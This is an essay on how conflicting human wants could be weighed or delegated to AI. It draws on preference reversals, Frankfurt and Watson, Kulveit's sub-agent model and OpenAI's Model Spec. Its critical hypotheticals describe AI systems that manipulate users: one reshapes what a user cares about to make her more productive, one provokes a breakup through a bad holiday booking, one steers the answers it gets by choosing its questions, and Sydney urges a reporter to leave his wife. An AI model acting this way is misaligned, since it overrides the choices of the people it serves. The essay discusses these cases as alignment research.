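Ruth's judgement can guide a copy only if she gives reasonably stable answers, and psychologists have found that people's answers can depend on how they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets, in which one bet offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a smaller chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

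Suppose the bets are a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $80. A woman chooses the first, but says she would sell it for $8 and the second for $12. According to her prices, the second bet is worth more to her, so no single utility function fits both her choice and her prices. A common explanation is that naming a price makes people concentrate on the amount they could win, while choosing makes them think more about their chance of winning.

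These *preference reversals* mostly occur in the direction just described. If a person's answers merely varied at random around a fixed value, reversals in both directions should be about equally common when the bets were worth about the same to her. Asking for the prices many times and averaging them would therefore not remove the effect. Averaging prices with choices would give a compromise, but the result would depend on the weight given to each kind of question.

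Ruth could give inconsistent answers for a similar reason. Asking her what salary would make the move worthwhile directs her attention to money, while she may think first of her father if someone asks which life she would rather lead. A program that learned from both kinds of answer would need a reason to trust one kind more than the other, and it would not find that reason in her answers.

Psychologists who study this effect often say that people construct their preferences when they need them, instead of looking them up. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree, and add that people construct these preferences from their reasons and values. They suggest that AI researchers should model how people put different values on one scale, or decline to. They think learning a single reward function from someone suits only narrow tasks in which that person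 is willing to use one scale.

A question can only shape a preference so much, though. Hardly anyone would prefer a 90% chance of $10 to a 90% chance of $80, however an experimenter asked. For Ruth, the dull remote job ranks below both other options across the whole range of weights, so no reasonable question is likely to make it her favourite. The effect is a problem mainly when the options are close, as City and Stay are.

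Evidence that people construct their preferences as they choose doesn't by itself show that Ruth must do the weighing herself. If a procedure produces a preference, a machine could run that procedure. But whoever designed the questions would then help create the preference, and Ruth could fairly ask why it should count as hers.

### Strength and authority

Her strongest want may not settle the matter either. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants to take a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When the craving wins, he feels that a force other than himself has made him act. Frankfurt contrasted him with what he called a wanton, who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is. The same craving might lead both of them to take the drug, but the addict wanted a different desire to win.

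Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) makes a related distinction between what a person desires and what she values. One of his examples is a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no value in doing so, not even a slight value that her love outweighs. A program that set weights by the strength of each desire would give the urge some positive weight, when it should leave the urge out. Accurate measurements of a common scale in the brain would not correct this mistake if the scale recorded only how strongly each option attracted her.

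Ruth may have a want of this kind. Suppose her strongest motive for staying is dread of the look on her father's face when she tells him she is leaving. This dread is distinct from her conviction that she owes him care, and on reflection she may think the dread should not affect her choice. Both wants favour Stay, so choosing it wouldn't show which of them had decided the matter. A machine that learned from the choice might later advise her to give in to anyone whose disappointment she feared.

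Frankfurt and Watson disagree about where authority comes from. For Frankfurt, it depends on which desires the person wants to be moved by. Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special standing. He thought authority comes from the person's judgements about what is worth doing. Frankfurt relied instead on the idea that once a person commits herself decisively to one of her desires, further questions about what she really wants no longer matter.

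Watson's account leaves more room for a substitute. A machine could learn what Ruth thinks worthwhile, ignore the dread, and work out which option her values support. It could do this before she had decided anything, and might do it better than she would at the end of a bad week. If Frankfurt is right, the machine could rely on commitments Ruth had already made, but it could not make a new one for her. Both accounts would lead to the same advice whenever her values clearly favoured one option. But if City and Stay are on a par, her values do not rank them, and a machine following Watson's account would have no further judgement of hers to apply. It could pick one for her, but by Chang's account only Ruth could give herself the new reason that would make one of them better.

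## Handing the weighing to a machine

Suppose Ruth gives an AI assistant access to her messages and calendar and asks it to do what she wants about the job. Its designers must first decide what the phrase "what she wants" refers to, because some of her wants favour leaving and others favour staying.

### Four things to align with

In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit guesses that a mind contains many sub-agents, each tracking one quantity, such as hunger or social status, and pushing for action when that quantity is off target. Each sub-agent may have something like a utility function, but the whole mind often lacks one, because its decisions come from sub-agents competing and bargaining. Kulveit has no formal training in neuroscience and was 80% confident in this picture. He describes four possible meanings of aligning a machine with such a mind and sees a problem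 with each.

Without asking Ruth anything, the assistant could follow the results of her weighing by doing whatever it predicts she will approve of. A want that loses the weighing would then have no influence on what the assistant does. A powerful assistant might also find it easier to change what Ruth approves of than to solve her problem. *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), by Kulveit and Hadshar, gives the example of someone who asks an AI to make her more productive at work. Her friends, family and hobbies take up her attention, so the AI makes her care less about them.

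The assistant could instead ask Ruth questions. Kulveit objects that carefully chosen questions can give one sub-agent more power than another. Suppose Ruth favours City in 80% of her answers to questions about colleagues and salary, but in only 30% of her answers to questions about winter evenings. If the assistant asks equal numbers of each, she favours City 55% of the time. This rises to 75% if nine in ten questions are about colleagues and salary, and falls to 35% if nine in ten are about winter evenings. The assistant can therefore produce a majority for or against City without lying. Kulveit adds that a machine that never asks questions can do much the same by acting in ways that provoke the desired feedback.

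A third possibility is to copy the whole process, for example by training a large network on data about Ruth until it predicts what she would want or approve of. The copy would then at least include the wants that usually lose. Kulveit mentions the risk of a copy so detailed that mistreating it would be a crime against a mind. He also worries about what happens when the copy gets more computing power than Ruth has.

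Finally, the assistant could try to work out for itself what Ruth wants it to do, and do that. But ambitious Ruth and anxious Ruth may each want to be the one it listens to, and whichever it starts with will confirm that it is serving the right one. Kulveit sees no reason to expect only one stable answer, and finds it less clear how anyone could check that a machine was aligned in this sense.

He also thinks that many proposals rely only on the part of the mind that produces speech. If that part mostly tracks what other people expect, a machine that interviews Ruth may learn the standards of her friends and relatives. Some of her wants may even be to agree with them. Kulveit suggests that observing a group of people who know one another well might reveal more than studying one of them alone.

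### More computing power for the parts

Kulveit worries that if we copy the whole process, some sub-agents may benefit more than others from extra computing power, and that the outcome may change even if they all benefit equally.

Unequal growth could change Ruth's decision. Suppose she searches for considerations in favour of each side of her conflict and chooses the side with more. In an afternoon, she finds 10 for care and 8 for work, so she stays. A copy of her with a hundred times the computing power finds more for both, but salaries are easy to calculate, while it is hard to predict how an 81-year-old will get on with a paid visitor. If the copy finds 80 for work and 30 for care, it takes the job, although its wants are the same as Ruth's. The longer search changed the decision because the considerations for work were easier to compute, which has nothing to do with how much they matter.

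Game theory shows how equal growth could also change the result. Suppose two of Ruth's sub-agents meet on ten evenings. Each evening, both earn 3 points if they both compromise and 1 point if they both fight. If only one fights, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. As long as neither looks ahead to the last evening, fear of retaliation can keep them compromising, for a total of 30 points each. If both can look that far ahead, they see that nobody can retaliate after the tenth evening, so both will fight then. That removes the reason to compromise on the ninth evening, and so on back to the first, so the cleverer pair fights every evening and earns only 10 points each.

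In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 interview with Filan, Kulveit doubted that a person's values would stay in the same equilibrium through even a few rounds of *amplification*, the step-by-step process of making a system more capable. He presented this as an intuition, and these examples show only that such a change is possible.

Designers could also discard Ruth's way of weighing and let the machine negotiate a compromise between her wants. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an AI to choose a holiday for her and her partner. After simulating years of her inner dialogue, the AI concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone and that she really wants to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The AI might be right about each of her wants, but it has overruled the decision to stay that she reached by weighing them.

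Better bargaining can also shift power for reasons that have little to do with values. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. The theorem covers policies that cannot be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off, with each party judging by its own beliefs. A machine following such a policy must tend over time to favour the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Each party accepts this in advance because it expects its own beliefs to be right.

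Suppose work and care start with equal weights. Care comes with a prediction that Ruth's father has a 40% chance of a good month, and work comes with a prediction of 80%. Each good month doubles the weight of work relative to care, so after three good months work counts eight times as much. Kulveit and Hadshar call this "somewhat cruel". Ruth would probably agree, since being too pessimistic about her father's health is no reason to care less about him.

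### A fair division among the parts

A commenter on Kulveit's 2018 post thought it would be good news if the mind were made of agents. If each sub-agent had its own utility function, the commenter reasoned, a designer would only need a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among them. Kulveit expects sub-agents to agree easily on some things, such as avoiding a horrible death. An assistant that served only those shared wants could still be very useful, but it couldn't help Ruth decide about the job.

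When sub-agents disagree, the designer first has to measure what each would gain. A sub-agent's behaviour doesn't determine the unit or the zero point of its scores, just as Ruth's gambles didn't determine hers. *Policy Aggregation*, a 2024 paper on combining the goals of several agents, therefore strongly favours methods whose results don't depend on either.

Several methods pass that test but give different results for Ruth. Rescaling each want to run from 0 to 1 and adding the results ranks City first, while the Nash product, with her current job as the baseline, ranks staying there first. Both methods are arguably fair, so the designer still has to choose between them.

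To divide fairly, somebody also has to decide which sub-agents have a legitimate claim, and their utility functions do not contain that information. In Watson's example of a mother with a sudden urge to drown her child, an even-handed division would give that urge a share. The commenter's proposal makes the problem clearer but leaves open the question of authority.

A commenter on *The self-unalignment problem* objected to handing such decisions to a machine at all. The commenter argued that people value thinking and arguing about values, so leaving these decisions to people should be one of the machine's ultimate goals. On this view, Ruth would lose something she values if she had no part in making the division, even if it were perfectly fair.

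### Agents made of agents

A mind relates to its parts much as a company relates to its departments, or a state to its citizens. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the chatbot Claude, Kulveit argues that researchers lack good mathematics for such cases. Game theory describes agents on the same level. Theories of voting describe how individuals produce a result, but that result is usually a decision or a contract rather than an agent. He wants a theory with agents at every level, in which each level can have its own beliefs, as well as goals about the others, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal.

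Kulveit told Filan that cults show what current theories miss. Members approve of what the cult does, and their utility functions match its aims, so by the usual measures nothing is wrong. Yet they seem to have lost some of their ability to act for themselves. Something similar could happen inside Ruth. If her sense of duty to her father suppressed her interest in work until she no longer felt it, she would be free of conflict, and a machine that counted satisfied wants would rate this as a good outcome. Kulveit calls this an *internal dictatorship* and prefers an arrangement in which each part benefits from belonging to the whole.

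A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* sketched a model of when a group counts as an agent. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. The model treats a choice as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it strictly better than every alternative. Suppose one player wants the results to match, the other wants them to differ, and each expects the other to outguess any definite choice. Tossing a coin is then best for both. But no goal could make two coin tosses strictly best for the pair, because some definite combination, such as two heads, would always serve that goal at least as well. The pair therefore has no goal that explains its choice, even though each player does. If a mind can be like this, a machine that tries to infer Ruth's goal from her behaviour may be looking for a goal that only parts of her have.

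A group can also behave sensibly without having a utility function. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when it has pepperoni, and the reverse when it has mushroom. No utility function over toppings fits this, but two sub-agents with opposite tastes and a veto each would produce it. Two such sub-agents could also explain why Ruth might refuse to move in either direction. A machine that treated her refusals as a bias would correct a mistake if she was counting losses double, but would override a veto if she had the two sub-agents.

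Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, calls his version of these ideas *Coalitional agency*. He argues that a weighted sum is a poor way to unite several agents because nothing in it protects each agent's interests after they merge. It also gives each agent a reason to lie. If a machine adds up Ruth's wants by how strong they appear, a want gets more weight when its strength is exaggerated. Her dread of her father's disappointment may already be exaggerated in this way.

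Ngo suggests that the parts should bargain over how to make decisions instead of over each outcome. For example, one part could divide the options and the other could choose. If the care part splits Ruth's free evenings into two sets and the friendship part picks one, the care part does best to make the sets equally good by its own standards, and gains nothing by misrepresenting what it wants.

The job offer can't be divided. Ngo expects some form of voting to be the best way to settle conflicts of value, and discusses a *random ballot*, in which each party's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that party's share of the vote. If Ruth's interest in the work and her care for her father each had half the votes, City and Stay would have equal chances, giving care an average score of 5 and interest an average of 6.5. If the firm improved the remote job until it scored 6 for care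 and 7 for interest, both would score higher by switching their votes to it.

This gives the parts a reason to compromise but doesn't set how many votes each should have. With Ruth's actual scores, it would leave her choice to chance. Commenters on *Coalitional agency* also discussed whether giving many sub-agents a say in every decision would lead to dysfunction or productive compromises. Ngo calls his own account vague and tentative, and Kulveit is still looking for his theory.

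### Ranked instructions

People already give chatbots conflicting instructions, so companies have to handle the conflicts without such a theory. Kulveit's favourite example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that Sydney gave the reporter the shocking story he probably wanted, though most people saw a machine out of control. Microsoft presumably wanted Sydney to be both engaging and inoffensive. Without an agreed way to resolve such conflicts, almost anything Sydney did could be interpreted as what somebody wanted.

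One commenter proposed that AI stop guessing at values, do as people say and avoid damage. Another replied that people disagree about what damage is, and asked whether leg-lengthening surgery would count.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, resembles this remedy in some ways. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that its general goals were too broad to dictate what a model should do when those goals conflict. The document therefore gives each instruction a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier 2025 version, listed the order at that time as platform, developer, user, guidelines and finally untrusted text. It also noted that the rules had previously stood outside this chain of command but were now part of it, so whoever controlled the platform level could change them.

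OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the ranking works. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, override anything a developer or user asks for, so a model should refuse to help build a bomb. Most other policies are defaults. A user who asks for an insulting joke about himself should get one, because his request outranks the default against abuse. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes made to the Model Spec in August 2026, including changes to its advice on teenagers and on questions with false premises, but none to the ranking.

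Unlike a weighted sum, a strict ranking always lets a small difference in the top priority override a large difference in a lower one. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for risk, and another scores 2 for each. If avoiding risk always came first, the model would give up 7 points of helpfulness to avoid 1 point of risk. If a developer trained the model on a weighted mixture of the two scores, it would choose the helpful answer unless risk counted at least 7 times as much. But with any fixed weight, enough helpfulness could justify any risk. OpenAI's hard rules prevent that for the worst cases, and the defaults allow flexibility elsewhere. A developer who learned the weights from people's judgements would also face the problem that those judgements depend on unrecorded moods and standards.

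The chain of command settles whose instruction counts. It helps much less with Ruth's conflict, because all her wants have the same authority. If she told her assistant in January to protect her evenings with her father, and in March to accept the job, both instructions would come from the user.

For grey areas, OpenAI adds lists of considerations and worked examples. A model acting on someone's behalf should prefer reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises, but must balance this against finishing the task quickly and well. An assistant following that advice would probably check with Ruth before sending her resignation, leaving her to weigh the options and decide for herself.

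OpenAI has also settled some trade-offs by deciding which goals its models should pursue. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first insists on an ethical justification. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that aim independently, because OpenAI would then be judging for everyone what is good for society. Even so, by telling its models to help with the plan, OpenAI has put the user's freedom ahead of concern about smoking.

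OpenAI expects that such decisions will still be needed as its models improve. It writes that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but that in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". A more intelligent assistant might predict more accurately how Ruth's father would cope, but the prediction would not determine how much that should count. OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules can cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour. It compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs later rulings for unforeseen cases.

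### Measuring the trade-offs

A developer can test whether a model follows the written policies. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of such tests. OpenAI says the set covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The company reports that compliance has improved broadly from one model to the next, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. Testing statements one at a time may miss conflicts between them. Fifty principles would form 1,225 pairs, and each pair could conflict in many situations. A model could also pass every test while making trade-offs that Ruth would reject, because the tests only measure compliance with the document.

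Another approach is to ask a model to choose between outcomes and infer a ranking from its answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models expressed clearer preferences and were more consistent when the same comparison appeared in different forms. The larger models also had fewer circular preferences of the kind May looked for in his students, and a utility function described their choices more accurately.

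*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on this work, describes the utility functions as *Thurstonian*. Models of this kind treat the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If μ is the average and σ the spread, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 1, 0 and −1, each with a spread of 1. The formula predicts that a language model will choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. If it actually chose A over C only 55% of the time, these utilities would describe it badly. The test can therefore fail, and passing it is real evidence of order in a model's answers.

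It is weaker evidence that the model has values. A program that always chose the outcome with the longer description would also be decisive and have no circular preferences. *How AI Systems Think About Education* presents the findings as a challenge to the common assumption that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data. But a consistent bias would produce consistent answers, so the findings and the assumption could both be true. The paper also cites research in which changing a model's internal representations changed its behaviour. Such experiments could show that a preference affects what a model does, which matters for safety, but not that anyone should want the model to have it.

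Coherence may even be a drawback in a machine that stands in for Ruth. If her wants have no single ranking, a model that answers from one would settle her conflict without her knowing. In 2018 Kulveit asked what would happen if a copy of a person's inconsistent motivations were selected for consistent behaviour. He thought one sub-agent might take control and eliminate the rest, the kind of dominance that Muraven's competing goals are supposed to prevent. The results in *Utility Engineering* are consistent with that concern but do not test it, because the models did not start out as copies of one conflicted person. They might have become more coherent because larger models interpret the questions more accurately.

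## Which research the answer favours

Researchers who want a machine to help someone like Ruth could study how her brain settles conflicts between her wants, look for a rule that could replace that process, or build assistants that leave the choice to her. The most helpful approach depends partly on whether her own weighing is indispensable.

### Matching answers to research

| If the weighing process is | Research that gains value | What it could do for Ruth |
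|---|---|---|
| Indispensable, because it draws on experience that a rule would leave out | Studies of how the process works | Show what a rule would miss |
| Indispensable, because the person creates the weights by choosing | Methods that keep the person choosing | Inform her without steering her |
| Replaceable by a stated rule | Combining rules and their justification | Give reasons to add her scores instead of taking the minimum |
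| Replaceable only by a learned copy | Tests of copies in new situations | Show whether a copy that fits her evenings can handle the job offer |
| Authoritative only in part | Ways to tell values from errors | Decide whether dread of her father's disappointment should count |

The last kind of research is useful whatever the answer. Designers need it to decide which wants to include in a rule, or which of Ruth's habits to leave out of a copy. In the fourth of Kulveit's meanings of alignment, an assistant works out for itself what Ruth wants it to do, but even then it has to decide which of her conflicting instructions to trust.

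### An example with invented payoffs

Suppose a research group can take on one project and thinks the probability that the process is indispensable is p. The payoffs here are invented, so they show only how the best choice depends on p.

| Project | Payoff if indispensable | Payoff if replaceable | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the process works | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9p |
| Combining rules | 2 | 6 | 6 − 4p |
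| Methods that defer to the person | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rule research is best when p is below 0.25, deferring methods are best between 0.25 and about 0.44, and process research is best above that. A group that knew the answer would never choose deferring methods, but they are the best choice in the middle range because they do reasonably well either way. If they were worth less than about 4.46, they would never be the best choice, and the group would switch directly from rule research to process research when p reached about 0.38.

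Learning the answer could also be worth a lot. At p = 0.4, the best the group can do is 5. If it learned the answer before choosing, it would expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, so the answer would be worth up to 2.6 points.

The 10 for process research is the most doubtful number, because it depends on why the process is indispensable. Chang thinks Ruth has to commit herself to one life before it can be better for her. If that is right, a machine could not make the commitment for her even with a complete account of her brain, and the 10 might belong to deferring methods instead.

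A field can divide its researchers among several kinds of research, and the first few people to study a topic usually accomplish more than the next few. If the value of each kind of research grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, and p = 0.5, the best division is roughly 42% on the process, 22% on rules and 35% on deferring methods. Even the least promising kind gets more than a fifth of the researchers, so it matters how many people already work on each.

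### The case for psychology

Sotala argues that AI safety has neglected psychology and cognitive science. Advice for newcomers recommends mathematics and computer science but rarely mentions these subjects. Yet Sotala thinks that only research centred on psychology can solve one of the field's main problems, which is to say what human values are. Psychology might also help with the problem of a machine that values diamonds and then learns new physics, so that it has to work out which things in its new picture of the world are diamonds. People seem to switch between incompatible mental models without much trouble, and Sotala suggests finding out how.

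The careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that most people would still do better to learn machine learning. Sotala agreed, if the choice was between the two. But 80,000 Hours added that the more people already use one set of tools, the stronger the case for others to learn a different one. That is why the example above divides researchers.

A critic objected that defining human values is a job for philosophy, because what people believe tells us little about what is good. Sotala answered that moral philosophers, after some 2,500 years, still have no theory that anyone could safely program into a powerful machine. A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat a single blissful experience. Sotala suspects that morality is too complicated to be captured by any set of principles short enough to write down.

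This is a good reason to distrust short moral theories, but it does not fully answer the critic, because measuring how strongly Ruth's dread influences her would not show whether it should count.

### Friends who are confused about values

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley (2020) proposed studying what kind of thing human values are before trying to teach them to a machine. Worley argues that alignment requires human values, that people are confused about what those are, and that nobody could check the answer if an AI found it. Worley treats values as the input to a decision process that produces preferences and behaviour. The best guess in the agenda is that values consist of *valence*, roughly how good or bad something feels, which would make them something like a common scale.

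In a comment on the agenda, Charlie Steiner accepted that the brain plausibly computes such a quantity but denied that it is what people mean by values. He thinks values are patterns that appear only at a higher level of description, where people talk about tastes and intentions.

Rohin Shah, summarising the agenda for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that people are confused about values but doubted that they need to clear up the confusion first. He wrote that he and his friends are all confused about human values, yet his friends are more or less aligned with him. AI systems that were like his friends but superintelligent sounded broadly fine to him.

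Worley replied that this kind of alignment works only because friends have little power to optimise. This is Wentworth's worry about rough measures, known as Goodhart's law. Suppose one plan in a thousand looks wonderful only because the planner has misunderstood what Ruth wants. A friend who considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one like this, while a machine that considers a thousand has a 63% chance. If the machine finds one, it will choose it because it looks best.

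Shah asked whether it would be good or bad for the world if one of your friends became ten times more intelligent. Worley expected it to be bad, because people are normally too ineffective for their mistakes to do much harm. Worley cited farm collectivisation under Stalin as a well-intentioned policy that power made worse. Shah didn't share that intuition. He accepted that a well-intentioned superintelligent system could make mistakes, but thought they were unlikely to be existential catastrophes.

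He also pointed out that he judges his friends by much more than their behaviour, since he has a general model of how people work. For an AI, he would want to know what its training rewards, and to question it early in training while he could still understand it. Worley answered that he needs such knowledge because behaviour alone can't show whether an AI is aligned, and that large errors would remain even with it.

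The disagreement depends on how common the badly misjudged plans are, and neither side measured that. If a friend's errors about Ruth are all small, considering more plans is likely to help her. But the example of friends is weaker evidence than it looks that nobody needs to understand values. Ruth's friends share most of her reactions, so they can anticipate that she would hate a plan to move her father into a home without asking him. They know this even if they can't state what they know, and a machine would have to get that knowledge from somewhere. Ruth can also argue with a friend and ignore the advice, so consulting a friend is closer to a deferring method than to handing over the choice.

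### Copying a bird

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, one commenter compared the proposal to Leonardo da Vinci's sketch of a flying machine. The sketch avoided obvious mistakes, such as including a beak, but nobody could build from it. The commenter thought researchers could either look for the laws of flight (decision theory, philosophy and mathematics) or copy a bird in as much detail as possible (neuroscience). The commenter expected copying to fail however long people worked on it, because nobody knows how to learn about goals by looking at brains or behaviour. Others thought that knowing how the brain measures value would be hugely useful.

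The psychologist Tom Griffiths uses the same comparison to defend the study of minds. In *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, he points out that birds and jets are constrained by the same aerodynamics because both have to stay in the air, so studying a bird's wings can reveal principles that also help to build a jet engine. He hopes to find similar principles of intelligence by studying people. The Wright brothers' example offers some support. Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll by changing the angle of their wingtips, and the brothers decided to turn their aeroplane in a similar way, although people dispute how much they learned from birds.

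*How cognitive science can contribute to AI* suggests a third use for the study of minds, as a source of research methods. It reports that methods such as good experimental design and reducing a complicated phenomenon to its essentials help consistently, while building knowledge about the brain directly into AI has generally not been the most effective approach. A researcher could use these methods to test whether Ruth's assistant responds to her father's health or only to the word "father".

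Engineers could abandon feathers and flapping because anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground. The comparison with flight fails in this important respect, since by McDowell's argument only Ruth or somebody who judges as she does could check whether a machine has weighed her wants correctly. Arrow's theorem is perhaps the nearest thing to a law of flight, because it shows what no procedure of a certain kind can do. But it doesn't specify how much Ruth's father's care should count, so even a complete mathematics of combining wants would leave researchers needing to learn from people.

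### Machines that reason like their users

Research on how the brain weighs competing wants could be useful even if an algorithm could replace that process, because people may refuse to delegate to a machine that reasons differently from them. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about important decisions. They asked 150 people in the United States to compare three imaginary AI systems of equal accuracy. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its answers. The second could, but its reasoning might seem foreign. The third gave accurate explanations and was designed to reason as a thoughtful, informed person would.

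In 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas and medical allocation, a statistically significant majority preferred the last system. People were least likely to have any preference about weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. When Keswani and colleagues asked about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information. Another quarter called this very desirable.

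If such preferences raised the payoff of process research from 1 to 4 when the process is replaceable, its expected payoff would be 4 + 6p. Process research would then have the highest expected payoff whenever p was above 0.2, and deferring methods would never be the best choice.

The survey is a small pilot, though, and its wording probably helped the winner, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more attractive words than "foreign". It also asked about a person's reasoning under good conditions, so a machine built to reason that way would not copy Ruth at the end of a bad week. Its designers would have to decide in which moods, and with how much information, she reasons best. Asking for human-like reasoning therefore raises the question of authority again.

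Keswani and colleagues also identify a gap that process research could fill. Several projects fit a weighted sum to people's choices without testing whether people reason that way, although many people in one set of interviews described rules with thresholds. Suppose Ruth rejects any plan that leaves her father alone for more than three days. A weighted sum might predict most of her choices, but it would wrongly imply that a high enough salary would make up for leaving him alone for a fourth day.

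### Short timelines

If very capable AI arrives soon, slow research may finish too late. Suppose process research has a chance q of finishing in time and is worth nothing if it doesn't. With the original invented payoffs, its expected value becomes q(1 + 9p). Even if the process is certainly indispensable, this research beats deferring methods only when q is above 0.5. Rule research could also finish too late. Even if the process is certainly replaceable, rule research needs at least a five-in-six chance of finishing in time to match deferring methods. The comparison assumes that deferring methods will be ready in time, which is plausible for simple ones, such as asking before an irreversible step.

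*New year, new research agenda post* describes what the slower research could achieve. The plan is to understand what people want from superintelligent AI well enough to write down a principled way of modelling people, including their preferences about how a machine should model them. Doing this before anyone builds such an AI could avoid much of the extra cost and delay of making it safe. The plan is attractive if there is enough time, but it gives little guidance on what to do otherwise.

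Shah doubted that modelling the source of people's values would be easier than modelling the values themselves, since he finds humans much easier to model than evolution. Worley agreed that modelling the source is harder, and called this a reasonable consideration for anyone "racing against the clock". On that view, it makes sense to start by extending methods that learn what people want in narrow tasks. But Worley expects those methods to fail and wants other work under way when they do. Unless some faster method has a fair chance of working, then, short timelines don't weaken the case for studying the structure of values first.

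### When AI does part of the research

AI systems could also speed up the slow research. *How to get that Friendly Singularity* suggested an extreme version of this, in which an AI would have the temporary goal of inferring the human utility function, with safeguards against doing harm in the meantime, and would then adopt the result as its own goal. The post argued that finding the function is a problem in neuroscience, so a potential superintelligence should be better at it than any human scientist.

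This seems partly right. Jagadish and colleagues have already used language models to design experiments and revise theories of choice. If such help raised the chance of finishing in time from 0.3 to 0.7, process research would rise from about 2.5 to 5.7 points at p = 0.8 and overtake deferring methods. However, AI that speeds up psychology may also speed up development of more powerful AI, which would leave less time to finish.

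A deeper problem with the rest of the proposal is that any method of inferring values, including Armstrong's, needs normative assumptions. An AI could gather evidence faster than people can, but more evidence would not justify those assumptions. Worley adds that people who don't understand values couldn't check what the AI found. Steiner thought they could trust its findings anyway if the process that produced them was trustworthy, but people would still have to establish what makes such a process trustworthy before relying on the result.

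Current practice suggests that they may not do this first. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024 and found that most never define values. So many of the papers used language models in place of people that the reviewers added a question to their checklist about whether a paper had consulted any humans. They warn that artificial data and AI judges could close off other ways for people to contest the values in a model. If an AI judge gave slightly too little weight to caring for a parent, every model trained on its ratings could inherit the error without anyone like Ruth having a chance to object.

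AI help therefore gives people less reason to start with the brain measurements, which machines may soon analyse better, and more reason to start by deciding which judgements should count and collecting good examples of them. Ruth, for example, thought for three months and reviewed her decision a year later, and faster computers would not have shortened that year.
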